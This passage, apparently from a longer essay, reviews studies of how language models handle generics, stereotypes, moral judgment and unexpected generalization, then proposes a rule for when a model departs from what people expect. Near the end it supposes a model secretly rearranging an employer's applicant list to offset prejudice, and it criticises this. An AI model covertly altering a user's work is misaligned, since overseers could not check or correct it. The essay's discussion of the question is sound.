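Someone who hears that Vawnsies love eating red flowers and then meets a Vawnsie should conclude very little about that person's taste in food. A model planning dinner for a Vawnsie should ask what that person likes to eat. It can still consider group membership, since age, for example, affects the right dose of many medicines, but it should treat membership as weak evidence that information about the person can override.

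#### The same pattern in language models

Language models learn from text full of generics and interpret generics much as people do. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) ran one of Gelman's experiments on vision-language models. They told a model that "all bears", "bears" (the generic) or "some bears" had an invented property, then asked whether the bear in a picture had it. Only two of the ten models passed preliminary tests of whether they could identify the pictures and understand "all" and "some". Both extended the property most readily after "all", less readily after the generic and least readily after "some", as children and adults do.

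That is reasonable, because "bears" suggests more than "some bears". But a model goes wrong when it treats a generic as true of every member of the group. Abassy and colleagues cite studies in which language models did this and struggled with exceptions. Their own study of twelve models found that the models weighed how common a trait is against how distinctive it is, roughly as people do. Unlike people, the models did not accept generics more readily when the trait was striking or dangerous. In this respect, copying people more closely would make a model worse, because a claim about a frightening trait needs as much evidence as any other claim.

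Models have also described subordinate racial groups as more uniform than dominant ones, according to work cited in *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey. It also cites work in which GPT-4's stories about Chinese people included references to kung fu. But models' biases do not always match people's. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compared people's and models' ratings of how close they could imagine being to various strangers. Most models shared people's bias against those who were unemployed or spoke no German, while many rated transgender people more positively than the human participants did.

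#### New prejudices from little evidence

Models can form new stereotypes, so removing the ones in their training data would not solve the problem. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models assigned tasks to members of invented groups that did not differ in ability. The models ended up giving different groups different tasks, more so than human participants did, and this tendency was stronger in newer and larger models.

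People do this when they stop exploring too early. A manager might try one worker from each of four groups and never again hire from a group whose worker failed. If every worker succeeds 80% of the time, all four will succeed in only 41% of cases (0.8⁴). In the other 59%, at least one group loses all further chances because of a single failure, and the manager never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Most of the remedies Wu and colleagues tried had little effect, but rewarding the models for exploring reduced the separation.

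A second experiment gives a less clear result. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, described two animal communities to nine models and 100 people. The larger community had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 good and 4 bad, so the proportion of good deeds was the same in both. When asked to choose a teammate, people picked the smaller community more than 40% of the time, while most models picked it significantly less often. The researchers conclude that models infer a connection between group size and good behaviour that does not exist.

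However, a Bayesian learner has slightly more reason to choose the larger community. If the learner starts out treating every rate of good behaviour as equally likely, its estimate after *g* good deeds and *b* bad ones is (*g* + 1)/(*g* + *b* + 2), which gives 67.9% for the larger community and 66.7% for the smaller. A model that always chose the higher estimate would never pick the smaller community, even though the two estimates are almost equal. This could still be unfair, because an employer who always favours the better-documented group will keep learning more about that group than about the others.

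### Moral and practical judgment

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried to give models human-like moral reasoning by training them on brain scans of people judging intentional and accidental wrongs. They also used a set of everyday moral questions. They then measured how well each model's internal activity predicted brain activity it had not trained on. The table shows the average correlation, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

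| Model | Before the extra training | Best result after it |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.273 |

The training made no significant difference to the match. Adding the scans did not improve the models' answers to the moral questions either, compared with training on the questions alone. These models had fewer than a billion weights, and scans of a few people are noisy training data, so these results do not rule out the approach.

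Success would have raised another problem, because people's brain activity reflects their careless and prejudiced judgments as well as their considered ones. There is no agreed test for moral judgments, whereas a biopsy can show that a pathologist was wrong. If two drivers glance at their phones and one hits a cyclist, most people blame that driver far more, and philosophers disagree about whether this is justified. A model asked for advice should explain the disagreement, because reproducing the common reaction would hide it.

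Models can pick up human biases in practical decisions without any special training. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found that GPT-4o and Qwen tended to follow reports of what other people had done, even when the reports clearly gave no information about those people's preferences. A model should disregard such reports, just as a shopper who learns that most customers bought the blue kettle because the others were sold out should not take this as a recommendation. The researchers warn that papers about biases could become self-fulfilling when models learn from them.

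### The cost of being right in unexpected ways

Even if a model should depart from human judgment in all these cases, human-likeness still matters alongside accuracy, because people decide when to rely on a model by generalizing from what they have seen it do. Someone who watches a model solve a hard equation may assume that it can also add up a shopping bill.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) collected data on how people make such guesses. It found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose to give them. In an invented example, a capable model impresses people so much that they give it 100 tasks, and it gets 90 right. They trust a weaker model with only the 50 tasks that look easy, and it gets 49 right. If a right answer earns one point and a mistake loses one, the capable model wins by 80 points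 to 48. If a mistake loses ten points, the capable model scores −10 and the weaker one scores 39. The weaker model scores higher whenever a mistake loses more than about 4.6 points.

Unexpected mistakes are also harder to catch, because a supervisor with limited time checks the answers that look doubtful. Unexpected correct answers are a problem too, since a pathologist who can't see the pattern behind a network's diagnosis cannot easily tell a discovery from a response to pink stain.

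Human-like generalization is only one way to make a model predictable. A pocket calculator doesn't do arithmetic the way people do, but people know what to expect from it. People can learn where an unfamiliar system is reliable, especially if its designers show them. But this takes time, and a frequently updated model may change before they have learned.

### A rule for choosing

A workable rule is that a model should report what is correct, but ask before doing anything people wouldn't expect. If a forager asks which mushrooms are "like this", and four that look similar are poisonous, the model should tell him. If it also controls his shopping account, it should not cancel his dinner ingredients for that reason without asking him. When there is no time to ask, it should prefer the action that is easiest to undo.

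How much the user's wishes count depends on who would be harmed by a mistake. A forager who knows about the metals from the mine may decide to eat those mushrooms himself, but he cannot decide that for his dinner guests. An employer may expect a model to drop applicants from a certain district, but the mistake would harm the applicants. The model should refuse to sort them that way and say so. If it secretly rearranged the list to offset the employer's prejudice, the result might be fairer, but nobody could check or correct what it had done.

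The rule also requires the model to flag when it departs from the expected reading, which most image classifiers cannot do. Before a hospital relies on a classifier, staff need to compare its answers with later biopsies, and until then doctors should treat its output as a second opinion. Chatbots can explain a departure, but people will stop reading the warnings if they appear constantly, so chatbots should mention only the departures that would change what the person does.

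To warn people about such mistakes, a model has to predict how they would generalize. It can warn a forager about a poisonous species only if it predicts that he will confuse it with an edible one. Researchers could adapt the experiments on word learning and similarity to test this. They could ask a model to predict how people will extend a name, and separately ask it which answer is correct, instead of measuring whether the model extends the name as people do.
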